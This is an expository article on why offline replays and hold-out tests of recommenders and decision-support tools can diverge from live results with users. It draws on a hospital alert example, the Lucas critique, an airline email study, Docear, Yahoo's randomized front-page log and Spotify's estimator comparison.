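# Testing decision-support tools on past data and with real users

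## What a test on past data assumes about users

A decision-support tool is software that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, hospitals use alerts to warn staff about patients, judges consult risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant, and people ask chatbots whether a symptom needs a doctor. Developers can test such a tool on records of past events, or give it to people and measure what they do with it. The two tests can give different results, mainly because records from before the tool existed don't show how people respond to it.

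A hospital might want software that reads patients' pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and warns the nurse in charge when a patient's condition is about to worsen. The hospital could run the software on last year's records and count how many of the patients who got worse it would have flagged, and how many false alarms it would have raised. This is offline evaluation, which scores a tool on stored data with no one using it. Specifically, it is a replay, an offline evaluation that runs a new tool over a log of past events and scores it against what people did or what happened. The hospital could instead switch the software on in half its wards and compare the patients there with patients in the other wards. This is human-in-the-loop evaluation, which measures the decisions or outcomes of people who have the tool, ideally against those of people who do not.

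Replay is cheap and repeatable, and it exposes no patient to untested software. Among researchers who build recommenders it is the normal method: Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, cite a count by which more than 70% of published studies rely on offline evaluation. They also spell out what the method takes for granted, namely that past clicks and purchases are a fair proxy for what people want, and that a tool which predicts the hidden part of the record will also recommend well. Eichinger and Lamichhane (2022), in *How Researchers Could Obtain Quick and Cheap User Feedback on Their Algorithms*, list six studies from 2011 to 2016 in which offline and online results diverged. (Usage varies. Eichinger and Lamichhane call a laboratory study with volunteers "offline" because it runs apart from any live system, although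 such a study does record how people respond.)

### The rule that no log contains

A log is a list of entries (x, a, y), where x is a situation, such as a patient's chart at three in the afternoon, a is the action that staff took, and y is the outcome. The staff chose actions by some rule h0, usually unwritten, so a = h0(x). In general, the rule that decided what people did or saw while the log was being recorded is called the logging policy, whether it was human or automatic.

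Now add a tool with output t(x). Staff see the patient and the output together, and they act on a new rule, a = hT(x, t(x)). The effect of the tool is then

(average of y when people follow hT) − (average of y when people follow h0).

Analysts can compute the second average from the log, but not the first, because nobody in the log had seen the tool's advice, t(x). A longer log does not help, because it only adds more decisions made under h0, without that advice. Logs also lack the outcomes of actions nobody took. Where the logging policy chose actions at random, analysts can fill this gap by reweighting the entries, but reweighting does not by itself show how people would act on advice they never received.

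The user response is what a person does once shown the output (follow it, ignore it, check less, take on different work), and hT is its formal description. A replay can't produce a number without some hT, so the tester has to assume one. The tester can assume that people will act as before, hT = h0. For example, the tester of a shop recommender hides each customer's last purchase and checks whether the tool would have listed it. Taken literally, this assumption means that the tool changes nothing, and the score measures how well the tool predicts the purchases of customers who have never used it. For alerts and diagnostic aids, the more natural assumption is that people will follow every correct output and otherwise do what they did before. Each correct flag on a case that people originally missed then counts as a case caught.

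*Triage Score* (2026), a paper on algorithmic recommendations to judges, distinguishes decisions made by the human alone, the human with the AI, and the AI alone. Past records can show what the human decided alone, and running the algorithm on those records gives the AI's decisions. The method relies on showing the judge the recommendation in a randomly selected subset of cases to estimate the decisions the human makes with the AI.

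Running the tool on live data also cannot show how users will respond to it if nobody sees the output. Hospitals often begin with this kind of test, called a silent trial or shadow mode. In the study *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the system ran on real X-rays while its findings stayed hidden from radiologists. This protected patients from any error the AI might have induced, but the trial could not record how radiologists would use the findings. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes silent trials more narrowly, as tests of whether the input data arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical. A study has to show clinicians the output to measure whether it changes what they do.

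### One hundred cases

Suppose that 100 patients in the hospital have a problem, and that staff without the alert catch 80 of them in time. The alert flags 90% of the patients staff miss. A test on past data counts the 80, adds 90% of the remaining 20, and predicts that staff with the alert will catch 98 in time.

Two things may go differently on the ward. Staff may heed only some of the flags, and they may catch fewer patients on their own now that the software is watching too. If c is the number they catch unaided and p the share of flags they heed, the total is

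c + 0.9 × p × (100 − c).

If staff act on only 60% of alerts (p) and catch 70 patients on their own (c) instead of 80, they miss 30. The alert flags 27 of these, and staff act on 16.2, which brings the total to 86.2. That is 6.2 more than the original 80, about a third of the gain of 18 estimated from the replay.

| Caught without help from the alert | Flags heeded | Total caught |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | no alert | 80 |
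| 80 | 100% | 98 |
| 80 | 60% | 90.8 |
| 70 | 100% | 97 |
| 70 | 60% | 86.2 |
| 56.5 | 60% | about 80 |

If staff catch fewer than about 56.5 patients on their own, the hospital does worse with the alert than without it. Each change also makes the other more harmful. If staff heed every flag and their own catch drops from 80 to 70, the hospital misses only one more patient, because the alert picks up nearly all the rest. If they heed 60% of flags, the same drop means 4.6 more missed patients. An offline test measures only the flag rate, the 0.9 in the formula, and improving it may not be the best use of effort. When staff catch 70 patients on their own and heed 60% of flags, raising the flag rate from 90% to 95% catches 0.9 more patients, while persuading staff to heed 80% of flags catches 5.4 more.

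The example favors the alert in two ways. It leaves out false alarms among healthy patients, which take up time and can lower p. It also keeps the flag rate at 90% even when staff start to miss different patients than before, and the software may not be as good at finding those.

### How behaviour changes

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, write out a version of hT for a judge who sees a risk score. The judge has a default decision and keeps it if the recommendation from the score is the same. If the recommendation differs, the judge switches with a certain probability, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. Most earlier work treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge, but Raji and Liu let it change with experience. It rises with the share of cases in which the judge sees a score, and falls as more of the scores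 are "high risk" and as the judge sees the algorithm make mistakes. They draw these modelling assumptions from psychology and economics and explore them in a simulation on data from an earlier trial, so the results show how a judge's response could shift, but not by how much.

Their model covers some of the ways in which hT can part from what a replay assumes. A fuller list runs as follows.

- Neglect: people do not act on the output, because they distrust it or never look at it. Adherence, the share of a tool's recommendations that users act on, is the usual measure.
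- Complacency: people check less carefully because a tool is also checking, as experimenters have found in cancer screening. It can lead to automation bias, which means following a tool's wrong output or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.
- Overload: more warnings arrive than people can deal with. Hospitals know the result as alert fatigue, in which staff ignore alerts, correct ones included, because there are too many or too many are false.
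- Learning: users find out over time where the tool is good and where it is poor, and trust it accordingly.
- A change in which tasks people do: they leave some work to the tool and turn their attention elsewhere.

Not all departures from a tool's advice do harm. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child-protection experiment in which outcomes improved when workers had an algorithm's risk scores, although they did not direct their investigations towards the children with higher scores. Instead, they used other information to make better choices. A replay that assumed that workers followed the scores would have modelled a response that did not occur. Because users can also improve on a tool's advice in this way, the 98 in the hospital example is not a strict upper limit.

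### The Lucas critique

The general form of this problem is familiar from economics. Economists had fitted large statistical models to past data and were using them to simulate untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that the equations in such models summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the decisions and therefore the equations. In Lucas's notation, the behavioural parameters θ are a function θ(λ) of the policy λ rather than constants, much as h0 changes to hT when a tool is introduced.

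In one of Lucas's examples, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises by more than they expected, they interpret part of the rise as a real improvement in their market and produce more. Past data will then show output rising with inflation, and a model fitted to those data will imply that permanently higher inflation permanently raises output. Once a government adopts a policy of higher inflation, however, sellers come to expect it, and output returns to its trend. The relationship in the data was real, and it would have kept producing good forecasts for as long as the policy stayed the same.

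Lucas therefore considered his objection only occasionally important for short-term forecasting but fundamental for comparing policies. The hospital's replay of last year's records is good evidence of how well the software forecasts which patients will worsen, but how many patients the hospital would save by switching the alert on is a policy question. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) explicitly connects Lucas's objection to algorithms used to make decisions about people, who may then change their behaviour to game the rule. In that case, the people who respond are those being assessed, whereas with decision support they are first of all the software's users.

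The argument shows that a prediction from past behaviour can fail, but not that it must. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, notes that American monetary policy had changed over several decades, yet statistical tests often found no break in the relationships that economists had estimated from past data. Rudebusch argues that the policy shifts were modest and that the relationships were not very sensitive to them. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, reply that the tests were too weak because they assumed that the random errors in the equations were equally large before and after the shift. With that corrected, the data show a break around the Federal Reserve's turn against inflation in the early 1980s. The two papers agree on the theory but disagree about the size of the effects. Size matters in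 decision support too. A small revision of a tool that staff have used for years may barely change their behaviour, so a replay could predict well. Introducing an alert on a ward that never had one is a larger change, so a replay may predict less well.

### From proxy tasks to field trials

Tests with people observe how users respond, but not all of them observe how users respond when making the actual decision. Proxy tasks, which replace the decision with something easier to score, are the furthest from practice. Researchers in explainable AI, who build systems that give reasons for their outputs, often show volunteers an explanation and ask them to predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared such a task with the decision it stands for in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants saw 24 photographs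 of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, wrong on a quarter of the meals, explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy version, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. Their accuracy was 64% with both kinds of explanation, but 62% of them said they would rather work with the AI that showed similar meals. In the other version, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with recommendations and explanations from the AI. Of these 65, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also rated it more trustworthy. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time if they saw similar meals and only 48% if they saw the list. The proxy task thus produced the opposite preference from the real task and did not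 reveal the difference in accuracy. In the real task, most people preferred the explanation that led to more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

The likely reason is that people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can skim or skip it when making a decision. A smaller experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures* fits this reading. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the explanations showing similar meals, as people did in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations. The participants in the main experiments were online workers looking at photographs of food, and the differences in their trust ratings were small, but a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

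The real-decision version was a user study, a human-in-the-loop evaluation on set tasks under controlled conditions. People in a user study choose how much to rely on the tool, so the study can detect neglect and automation bias. It is usually too short for participants to learn much, and they cannot move their effort to other work because the experimenter sets the tasks. To observe these effects, a tester needs a field trial, a human-in-the-loop evaluation in ordinary work or life. An A/B test is a field trial that randomises the users of an online service.

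Field trials come closest to measuring hT, but they measure it under trial conditions. In one trial that Raji and Liu examine, a judge in Wisconsin saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore a score that is missing half the time but rely on one that is always there. If so, the trial would understate the effect of full adoption. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, raises a similar concern that advisers may rely on the tool less after the trial than during it if its false positives increase.

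Developers also retrain their models far more often than anyone can run a trial. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) try to use the results of a randomised trial to estimate the effect of a model that was not in it. They run the new model on the trial's patients and make two assumptions that are weaker than those of a replay. The first is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. The second is that users trust a model more on the kinds of patient for whom it is more accurate, so its correct predictions there help more and its errors there hurt more. From these assumptions and known limits on how good or bad an outcome can be, they derive a lower and an upper bound on the new model's effect. The first assumption fails if, for example, physicians act against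 the model's predictions. Trial data can reveal such a failure, but an assumption that passes this check may still fail for the next model.

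## Recommending flights: two algorithms that changed places

*Things change* (Jung, Salminen and colleagues, 2020) compares two algorithms for choosing which destinations a major international airline suggests to its customers by email. On records of past bookings, the first algorithm scored 47% and the second 20%. When the airline sent the suggestions to customers, the first scored 19% and the second 30%. Taken at face value, these results mean that the wrong algorithm did better in the test on past data, but whether that is true depends on what the percentages measured.

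### Hiding the last booking

The shop example, in which the tester hid each customer's last purchase, was a hold-out test, the usual replay for a recommender. For an airline customer who has booked London, Rome, London, Bangkok and Rome, in that order, the tester gives the algorithm the first four bookings and asks for five places the customer might book next. If Rome is on the list, the customer counts as a hit. The tester repeats this for every customer and reports

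score = (customers whose hidden booking is on the list) ÷ (all customers tested).

Researchers often call this figure "precision at 5", although precision strictly means the share of the five suggestions that were right. With one hidden booking, that share cannot exceed 20%, so a score of 47% is almost certainly a hit rate.

The customer booked Rome without seeing any list, so an algorithm gets a hit for recommending a trip the customer had already decided on, even though the recommendation would achieve little. It gets a miss for recommending a city the customer had never thought of but would have booked at once if someone had mentioned it.

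Testers also have to choose which bookings to hide. Sun (2022) lists five schemes, ordered by how closely they resemble a live service. In the closest, the tester goes through all users' actions in chronological order, predicts each one from what was known at that moment, and then adds it to the training data. A simpler and widely used scheme hides bookings at random, but Mancino and colleagues point out that this can let an algorithm learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict.

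### The airline's emails

The first algorithm was an ensemble, which merges the predictions of several classifiers. The second used collaborative filtering, which looks for customers with similar histories and suggests their recent destinations. The team trained both on two years of bookings and tested them on the records of about 100,000 customers. *Forecasting the nearly unforecastable* (Thirumuruganathan, Jung and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by largely the same researchers, reports that simply listing the five most popular destinations scored 19%. It also gives collaborative filtering a score of 24.8% instead of 20%, without explaining the difference. On either figure, collaborative filtering did only a little better than the popularity list, while the ensemble did more than twice as well.

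For the live test, the team picked 10,000 customers at random. The airline emailed suggestions from the ensemble to 4,500 of them and suggestions from collaborative filtering to another 4,500. The remaining 1,000 were the control group and received nothing. Each email recommended one of the selected destinations and offered bonus miles for booking within a set period. Bookings in the two emailed groups were 16% higher than in the control group.

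### What the live percentages counted

Thirumuruganathan and colleagues describe the live score as measured by "customers selecting the predicted destinations", which doesn't specify the denominator. It probably wasn't everyone who received an email. The airline's data held 27 million bookings by nearly 20 million customers over about two years, or roughly two bookings per customer every three years, so it would be extraordinary if 30% of a random sample booked a suggested city during one promotion. The reported overall score of 23% doesn't fit either, because two groups of 4,500 with scores of 19% and 30% would average 24.5%.

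More plausibly, the team divided by the number of customers who booked any flight. An overall score of 23% would then mean that the ensemble group had 1.75 times as many bookers as the collaborative filtering group. For every 100 bookers in the collaborative filtering group, 30 of whom chose a suggested city, the ensemble group would have had 175 bookers, 33 of whom chose one. The ensemble would have had the lower percentage but slightly more customers flying to a suggested city, and far more bookings overall.

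These figures are rounded and the 23% may be a mistake, so the calculation is not evidence that the ensemble won. But the reversal means little without the number of bookings in each group, which Thirumuruganathan and colleagues do not report. If only 100 people in each group had booked, a gap of 11 points could be due to chance.

### Why the scores may have moved

Even if the percentages are comparable, the study's design cannot show which of the possible causes was responsible for the change. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues think it most likely that customers' tastes had changed since the bookings in the data. *It's time to consider time when evaluating recommender system algorithms* (2017) reports that in two other recommenders, which suggest research papers, the effectiveness of algorithms changes as the numbers of users and items change. To look for changes over time without emailing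 customers, testers can train an algorithm on the first eighteen months of a two-year log and test it on the last six.

The emails may also have changed what people booked. Suppose each algorithm suggests one city to each of 100 customers by email. With algorithm A, 50 customers would have booked the suggested city anyway, and the emails persuade nobody else. With algorithm B, 20 would have booked it anyway, and the emails persuade another 10. A hold-out test would score A at 50% and B at 20%. In a live count of bookings that match the suggestions, A would still lead by 50% to 30%, although only B brought the airline new business.

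Persuasion of this kind can raise a score but can't easily lower one, since few customers would cancel a trip to Rome because the airline recommended Rome. It could therefore explain why collaborative filtering rose to 30%, but not why the ensemble fell from 47% to 19%. A change in the measure is a plausible explanation for that fall. The offline test allowed each algorithm five guesses, whereas each email recommended one destination. An algorithm that includes the right city in its five guesses for 47% of customers may well rank it first for only 19%. If the live score counted only the city in the email, the ensemble's score could have fallen that far with no change in customers' behavior.

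The 1,000 customers who received no email could have helped to separate these explanations. The team could have run both algorithms on them without sending the suggestions, then counted how many booked a suggested city anyway. Comparing that count with the score on past bookings would have shown the effect of drift and the new measure, and comparing it with the emailed groups would have shown the effect of the emails. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues report only a comparison of total bookings, so the 16% rise combines the effects of the suggestion, the bonus miles and the reminder to book a flight. With so few customers in the no-email group, the rise could also be due to chance unless at least about one in seven of them booked.

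### A second model and a better control group

The team then built a more elaborate ensemble, the Next Likely Destination model. It combined two standard prediction methods with hand-checked rules (for instance, that most expatriates fly home at Christmas) and a component that keeps learning from results. On past bookings, its first guess was right 89% of the time. The airline then emailed 35,000 customers. For 95% of them, the email promoted a destination the model had predicted, and for the other 5%, a random one it had not predicted. Both groups could earn bonus miles if they booked within two weeks.

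| Algorithm | Score on past bookings | Score with emailed customers |
|---|---|---|
| Five most popular destinations | 19% | not tried |
| Collaborative filtering | 20% or 24.8% | 30% |
| First ensemble | 47% | 19% |
| Next Likely Destination model | 89% | 51% |

The model scored 51% with customers, but the people who received its predictions booked no more flights than those who received a random city. This control group is more informative than the earlier one because both groups received an email and an offer, and only the choice of destination differed. Some customers whose destinations are easy to predict have little need of an email, such as an expatriate who flies home every December. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues suggest that the random cities may have attracted people because they were surprising. It is also possible that neither kind of email had any effect, but checking this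 would have required a third group that received no email.

The drop from 89% to 51% is probably due in part to an inflated offline score. The team split the bookings at random, keeping the trips in the training and test sets similar, so the model could learn from bookings made after those it had to predict. It could also abstain when unsure. Without that option it scored 65%. Since it could skip at most a tenth of cases, abstaining alone could have raised this to no more than 72%, so something else must also differ between the 65% and 89% figures. The live score left out customers who booked the predicted city shortly after the two-week limit.

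### Suggesting papers to researchers

The airline's two tests involved different people at different times. When experimenters ran offline and online tests with the same participants, the ranking of the algorithms by offline accuracy still clearly contradicted the online ranking. In a comparison using films, the offline accuracy of most algorithms predicted fairly well how people rated films they had already seen, but poorly how they rated films they had not. The hidden items in a hold-out test are ones the person has already found, so the test is least informative about unfamiliar suggestions, which are often the reason for having a recommender.

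Beel (2015), in *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps*, made a more detailed comparison using Docear, a program in which researchers keep notes and references as branching diagrams called mind maps. Beel tested many variants of Docear's recommender, which the software assembled at random each time it made suggestions. Between March 2013 and August 2014, Docear showed 430,893 suggestions to 4,700 users, and Beel recorded the share they clicked. Some users also rated the suggestions. For the offline test, Beel removed the paper a user had most recently added to their mind maps and checked whether a variant would suggest it.

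The hold-out test did fairly well at choosing settings within one method, and a developer who followed it would have ended up close to the best ones. It correctly predicted that ignoring very common words such as "the" would improve the suggestions. Describing each user's interests with 101 to 250 words scored best in the test, while users gave the highest ratings when the software used 26 to 100. For the number of latest mind-map entries to analyse, 100 to 499 scored best in the test, while users preferred suggestions based on 50 to 99.

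Offline tests were less accurate for comparing different methods. They ranked three of Docear's methods correctly but greatly overstated the differences between them. Two of the methods matched papers either to the words in a user's mind maps or to the works cited there. Matching by words appeared four to ten times as effective offline, but users clicked and rated the two methods' suggestions almost equally. The third method suggested guides to academic writing to everybody, regardless of their mind maps. It scored close to zero offline, yet users clicked 4.11% of its suggestions, a respectable share, though lower than for the other two methods.

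The results for the writing guides also depend heavily on which outcome the tester counts. Users would save a paper's reference details if they planned to cite it. They rarely did this for the guides, but did it for about a quarter of the papers they downloaded from the other two methods. The hold-out test scored algorithms on papers that users had cited in their mind maps, so a score near zero was a roughly accurate forecast of citing but a bad forecast of clicking. Beel prefers clicks here, arguing that a researcher can find a writing guide useful without ever citing it.

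Registered users clicked 5.32% of suggestions and anonymous users 3.86%, although in the offline test, suggestions for registered users were about half as accurate as those for anonymous users. Beel suspects that anonymous users worry more about privacy and hesitate to open unknown links, but did not test this. People who asked for suggestions clicked 9.14% of them, against 3.67% when Docear displayed them unprompted. Those who ask are presumably more interested, but a hold-out test cannot measure the effect of asking because nobody in it requests suggestions.

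Across all these comparisons, clicks had a correlation of 0.78 with users' ratings, but only 0.28 to 0.48 with the four offline measures. The offline measures correlated more strongly with ratings, at 0.55 to 0.67. Beel concludes that researchers should not use hold-out tests of this kind for research-paper recommenders until they can tell when such tests mislead. One reason is that people use a recommender because they do not know all the relevant papers, so a test that treats their existing collection as the full set of right answers will penalise an algorithm for finding something better. The argument is sound, but it is weaker when a tester compares two settings of the same method, since both will tend to lose points in the same way. That may be why the test did better at comparing settings than at comparing methods.

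### Logs shaped by an earlier recommender

Most services that test a new recommender already have an old one whose suggestions have influenced the log, so the logging policy is partly the old algorithm. The airline had no recommender, but its marketing department was already sending emails that promoted one to five destinations, and some of the bookings in the data may have been responses to them. Fan, Ji and colleagues raise a similar concern in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* about a standard collection of film ratings. The way the platform gathered the ratings partly explains why a user rated a particular film.

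A recommender can distort the hold-out test used to choose its replacement. For example, without recommendations, a travel site's customers make 60 of every 100 bookings to Rome and 40 to Paris. The site then installs a recommender that promotes Paris, and half of the Rome bookings switch, so the log now shows 30 bookings to Rome and 70 to Paris. The site uses this log to test two possible replacements, one that always suggests Rome and one that always suggests Paris. They score 30% and 70%, so the test favors the one that resembles the old recommender. If the site trains each new recommender on the log collected under the previous one, the preference for Paris can sustain itself.

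One remedy is to weight the items. The tester changes how often the test hides each city's bookings until each city's share of the hidden bookings matches its share in a period before the promotion. Here the tester would hide Rome bookings twice as often (60 ÷ 30) and Paris bookings about 0.57 times as often (40 ÷ 70). The two candidates then score 60% and 40%, as they would have on the original log.

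The method needs a log from before the promotion, and it assumes that the promotion caused the whole shift. If Paris had also become cheaper, the weights would cancel out a real change in demand. Services that choose some of their suggestions at random can correct more precisely with importance weighting. Like any replay, the corrected score also leaves out how customers respond to the new suggestions. The uncorrected log does show that half of the people bound for Rome could be persuaded to go to Paris, but it contains no comparable evidence about the Rome recommender because the site never promoted Rome.

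### Why hold-out tests remain the norm

Mancino and colleagues still describe offline evaluation as the dominant method of academic research in 2026, though the count of published studies they cite dates from 2023. Much of the reason is that a live comparison requires a working service with enough users, which few academics have. Recruiting volunteers can be hard too. Beel advertised a user study of Docear in a newsletter with 8,676 recipients, on social media and on the program's homepage. The blog post explaining the study had 248 readers, and one person took part.

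Offline tests can also be repeated. Researchers anywhere can run a new algorithm on the same public dataset and compare it with earlier ones under the same conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the airline's promotion. Offline tests allow far more comparisons, too. Thirumuruganathan and colleagues compared their second model with its own components and with four rival methods, broke the results down by season and by customers' loyalty level, and repeated each experiment ten times on different samples of the data. The live test of the same model produced one accuracy score and one comparison of bookings.

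Developers also use hold-out tests to screen out poor candidates before exposing customers to them. This is reasonable for catching programming errors and for tuning a method already in use, where the Docear results were encouraging. It is riskier for choosing between different kinds of algorithm. A developer with room for only one candidate in the live test would have dropped collaborative filtering at the airline and the writing guides at Docear. Live-testing a low-scoring candidate of a different kind alongside the favourite loses some clicks or bookings if that candidate fails, but it lets the developer find out whether the offline test underrated it.

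## Recommending news and playlists from randomised logs

In November 2009, Yahoo picked the main story on its front page at random for some visitors and recorded whether they clicked. Offline evaluation is most likely to work with logs like this. Yahoo's log shows how readers responded to suggestions they saw, while the hold-out test at the airline could only check which cities customers had booked without a suggestion. In a log entry (x, a, y), the action a is here the recommendation itself and y is the reader's response to it, so testing a recommender requires far fewer assumptions about users than testing a hospital alert.

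### Replaying Yahoo's front page

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used this log to test algorithms that choose the main story. Editors maintained a pool of about 20 articles, and the measure was the click-through rate, the share of visits in which the reader clicked the main story. The replay goes through the log one visit at a time:

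1. The new algorithm receives what Yahoo knew about the visitor, such as age and gender, and picks an article from the pool.
2. If Yahoo showed that same article on that visit, the tester keeps the visit and notes whether the reader clicked.
3. If Yahoo showed a different article, the tester discards the visit, because nobody knows how the reader would have responded to the algorithm's choice.
4. At the end, the tester divides the clicks by the number of visits kept.

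Discarding most of the log does not bias the result, because chance alone decides which visits are kept. With four equally likely articles, Yahoo had a one in four chance of showing whichever article the algorithm picks. That chance is the same for keen readers and for people who never click, so the visits kept are a random quarter of the total, and in each of them the reader saw what the new algorithm would have shown. If Yahoo had shown football stories mainly to football fans, the visits kept for an algorithm that shows football to everybody would come mostly from fans, and its click rate would look too high.

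Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of surviving visits is as likely in the replay as it would be in live service. The proof covers algorithms that learn from clicks as they go, provided they learn only from the surviving visits. It assumes that visits are independent and that the mix of readers and articles stays the same.

With K equally likely articles, only one logged visit in K can be used, so Yahoo's 40 million events shrink to about 2 million for a pool of 20. For a fixed algorithm, the typical error grows with the square root of K, so quadrupling the pool to 80 articles would double it. The service also loses clicks while it collects the log, because random stories are usually worse than well-chosen ones.

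Li and colleagues checked the method using a second group of visitors over the same ten days. These visitors saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate at the time, with estimates updated every five minutes. When the team replayed this rule on the random log, the offline click rate was very close to the live one on each day, and the rates for individual articles also matched well.

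The match depended on a correction for repeated views. Visitors in the live group often saw the same leading story several times, while those in the random group mostly saw a different story each time. People may be less likely to click a story they have already passed over, so Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of one story by the same person as a single view.

The team also compared three learning algorithms, which chose the most popular story overall, the most popular story within each of 18 age and gender groups, or a story for each individual reader. The absolute click rates offline did not match the live ones, partly because Yahoo sometimes forced a story onto the page for business reasons that the log did not record. If those rules affected all algorithms equally, the ratio of offline to live clicks each day should be the same for every algorithm. When the team plotted one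 algorithm's daily ratios against another's, the slope was 1.02 for the overall and group versions and 1.11 for the overall and individual versions, where 1 would be ideal. The replay was fairly good for comparing algorithms even when its click rates were wrong, though the second slope suggests there may be some error in the comparison.

### Reweighting a log that is only partly random

Few services are willing to choose everything with equal probability. More often, they add some randomness to their usual algorithm and record how likely it was to make each choice. This probability is called the propensity, and the standard way to use it is the inverse-propensity estimator:

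estimated value = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / π0(a|x)] r

The sum runs over the n visits in the log. π0(a|x) is the probability that the old algorithm would choose item a for visitor x, π(a|x) is the same probability for the new algorithm, and r is the reward, for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. If the new algorithm is five times as likely as the old one to show an item, each logged click on that item counts five times.

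Suppose that a log holds 1,000 visits and three stories, and that all visitors are alike:

| Story | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Times shown | Clicks | Reweighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Politics | 40% | 40% | 1 | 400 | 32 | 32 |
| Science | 10% | 50% | 5 | 100 | 12 | 60 |

The old algorithm earned 94 clicks, a rate of 9.4%. The reweighted clicks add up to 102, so the estimate for the new algorithm is 10.2%. Yahoo's replay is essentially the special case in which the old algorithm chose every option with equal probability and the new algorithm chooses without randomness, so matching visits all get the same weight and the others get zero.

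Most of that 10.2% comes from 12 people who clicked a science story. With slightly different luck, there could have been 9 or 15, and the estimate would have been 8.7% or 11.7%, below or above the old algorithm's rate. Three more or fewer clicks on sport would have moved it by only 0.06 percentage points. The estimate is even more sensitive to clicks on stories the old algorithm rarely showed. If it had shown science just once in the 1,000 visits, with a probability of 0.1%, the weight would be 500, and a click from that one reader would add 50 percentage points to the estimate.

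The usual remedy is clipping, which means capping the weights. With a cap of 2, the 12 science clicks count as 24 instead of 60. This steadies the estimate but lowers it to 6.6%, which makes the new algorithm look much worse than the old one. Clipping biases the estimate against the new algorithm because the largest weights belong to items that it shows far more often than the old one, and those are the items where it was meant to be better. Testers can recover some of the loss by normalising, or dividing by the sum of the weights (here 700) instead of the number of visits. That gives 9.4%, which is closer to 10.2% but still shows no improvement over the old algorithm.

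Another remedy combines reweighting with a model that predicts clicks. In the doubly robust estimator that Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, apply to this problem, the tester first predicts the reward of the new algorithm's choices and then uses the log to correct the predictions:

estimated value = (1/n) Σ { m(x) + [π(a|x) / π0(a|x)] × (r − r̂(a, x)) }

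Here r̂(a, x) is the predicted reward for showing item a to visitor x, and m(x) is the average prediction over the items the new algorithm might show that visitor. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of the two errors. For a story with a 12% click rate, a prediction that is 2 percentage points off and a probability that is 10% off produce a bias of about 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 points for plain reweighting.

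When the service has recorded its probabilities exactly, the predictions can help only by reducing variance. They remove much of the luck in how often and to whom the old algorithm showed a story, but not the luck in whether a given reader clicks. In the example, getting 15 science clicks instead of 9 would still raise the estimate from 8.7% to 11.7%. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) note in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* that this is the main problem in online advertising, where only about one display in a thousand leads to a click, so a click model barely reduces the variance.

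### Playlists at Spotify

The music service Spotify ran one of the more thorough comparisons of these estimators with live results. Its home screen offers each user playlists from a set of about 200, plus some they have recently played. In summer 2018 the company tested a baseline algorithm and 11 alternatives live, each on about 1% of users. A playlist counted as a success if a user who saw it streamed at least one of its tracks for 30 seconds. Gruson, Chandar and colleagues then estimated the same success rates from separate logs and compared the two rankings of the algorithms (*Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, 2019).

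Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Twelve algorithms form 66 pairs, so tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by 66. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if one of them is random.

| Offline estimate | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Rank of the live winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights clipped at 100,000, normalised | 0.636 | 54 | 2nd |
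| Weights clipped at 1,000,000 | 0.424 | 47 | 4th |
| Weights clipped at 100 | 0.333 | 44 | 7th |
| Fully random log, no clipping | 0.394 | 46 | 6th |

Only the first result is clearly better than chance. The two best algorithms took the top two places, though in reverse order, and a team that live-tested the top six would have included four of the best five. The third result is the most misleading, because heavy clipping made the estimates look precise. Nearly all differences between algorithms were statistically significant, yet the algorithm ranked first came fourth from last when tested with users. The fully random log should have been the least biased, but it held only 6,285 sessions because Spotify was reluctant to show many people a shuffled home screen.

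Even the best estimator predicted the size of the gains poorly. The live winner beat the baseline by 56%, but the offline estimate was 159%, and the estimates for the other ten alternatives were also too high. Every gain is measured against the same baseline, so underestimating that one algorithm could have inflated them all. Gruson and colleagues also used the live results to identify the best estimator, so a team that has to choose its settings in advance may do worse. However, the choice of ceiling was not critical. With normalisation, the offline estimates made the live runner-up the most likely winner over a wide range of ceilings.

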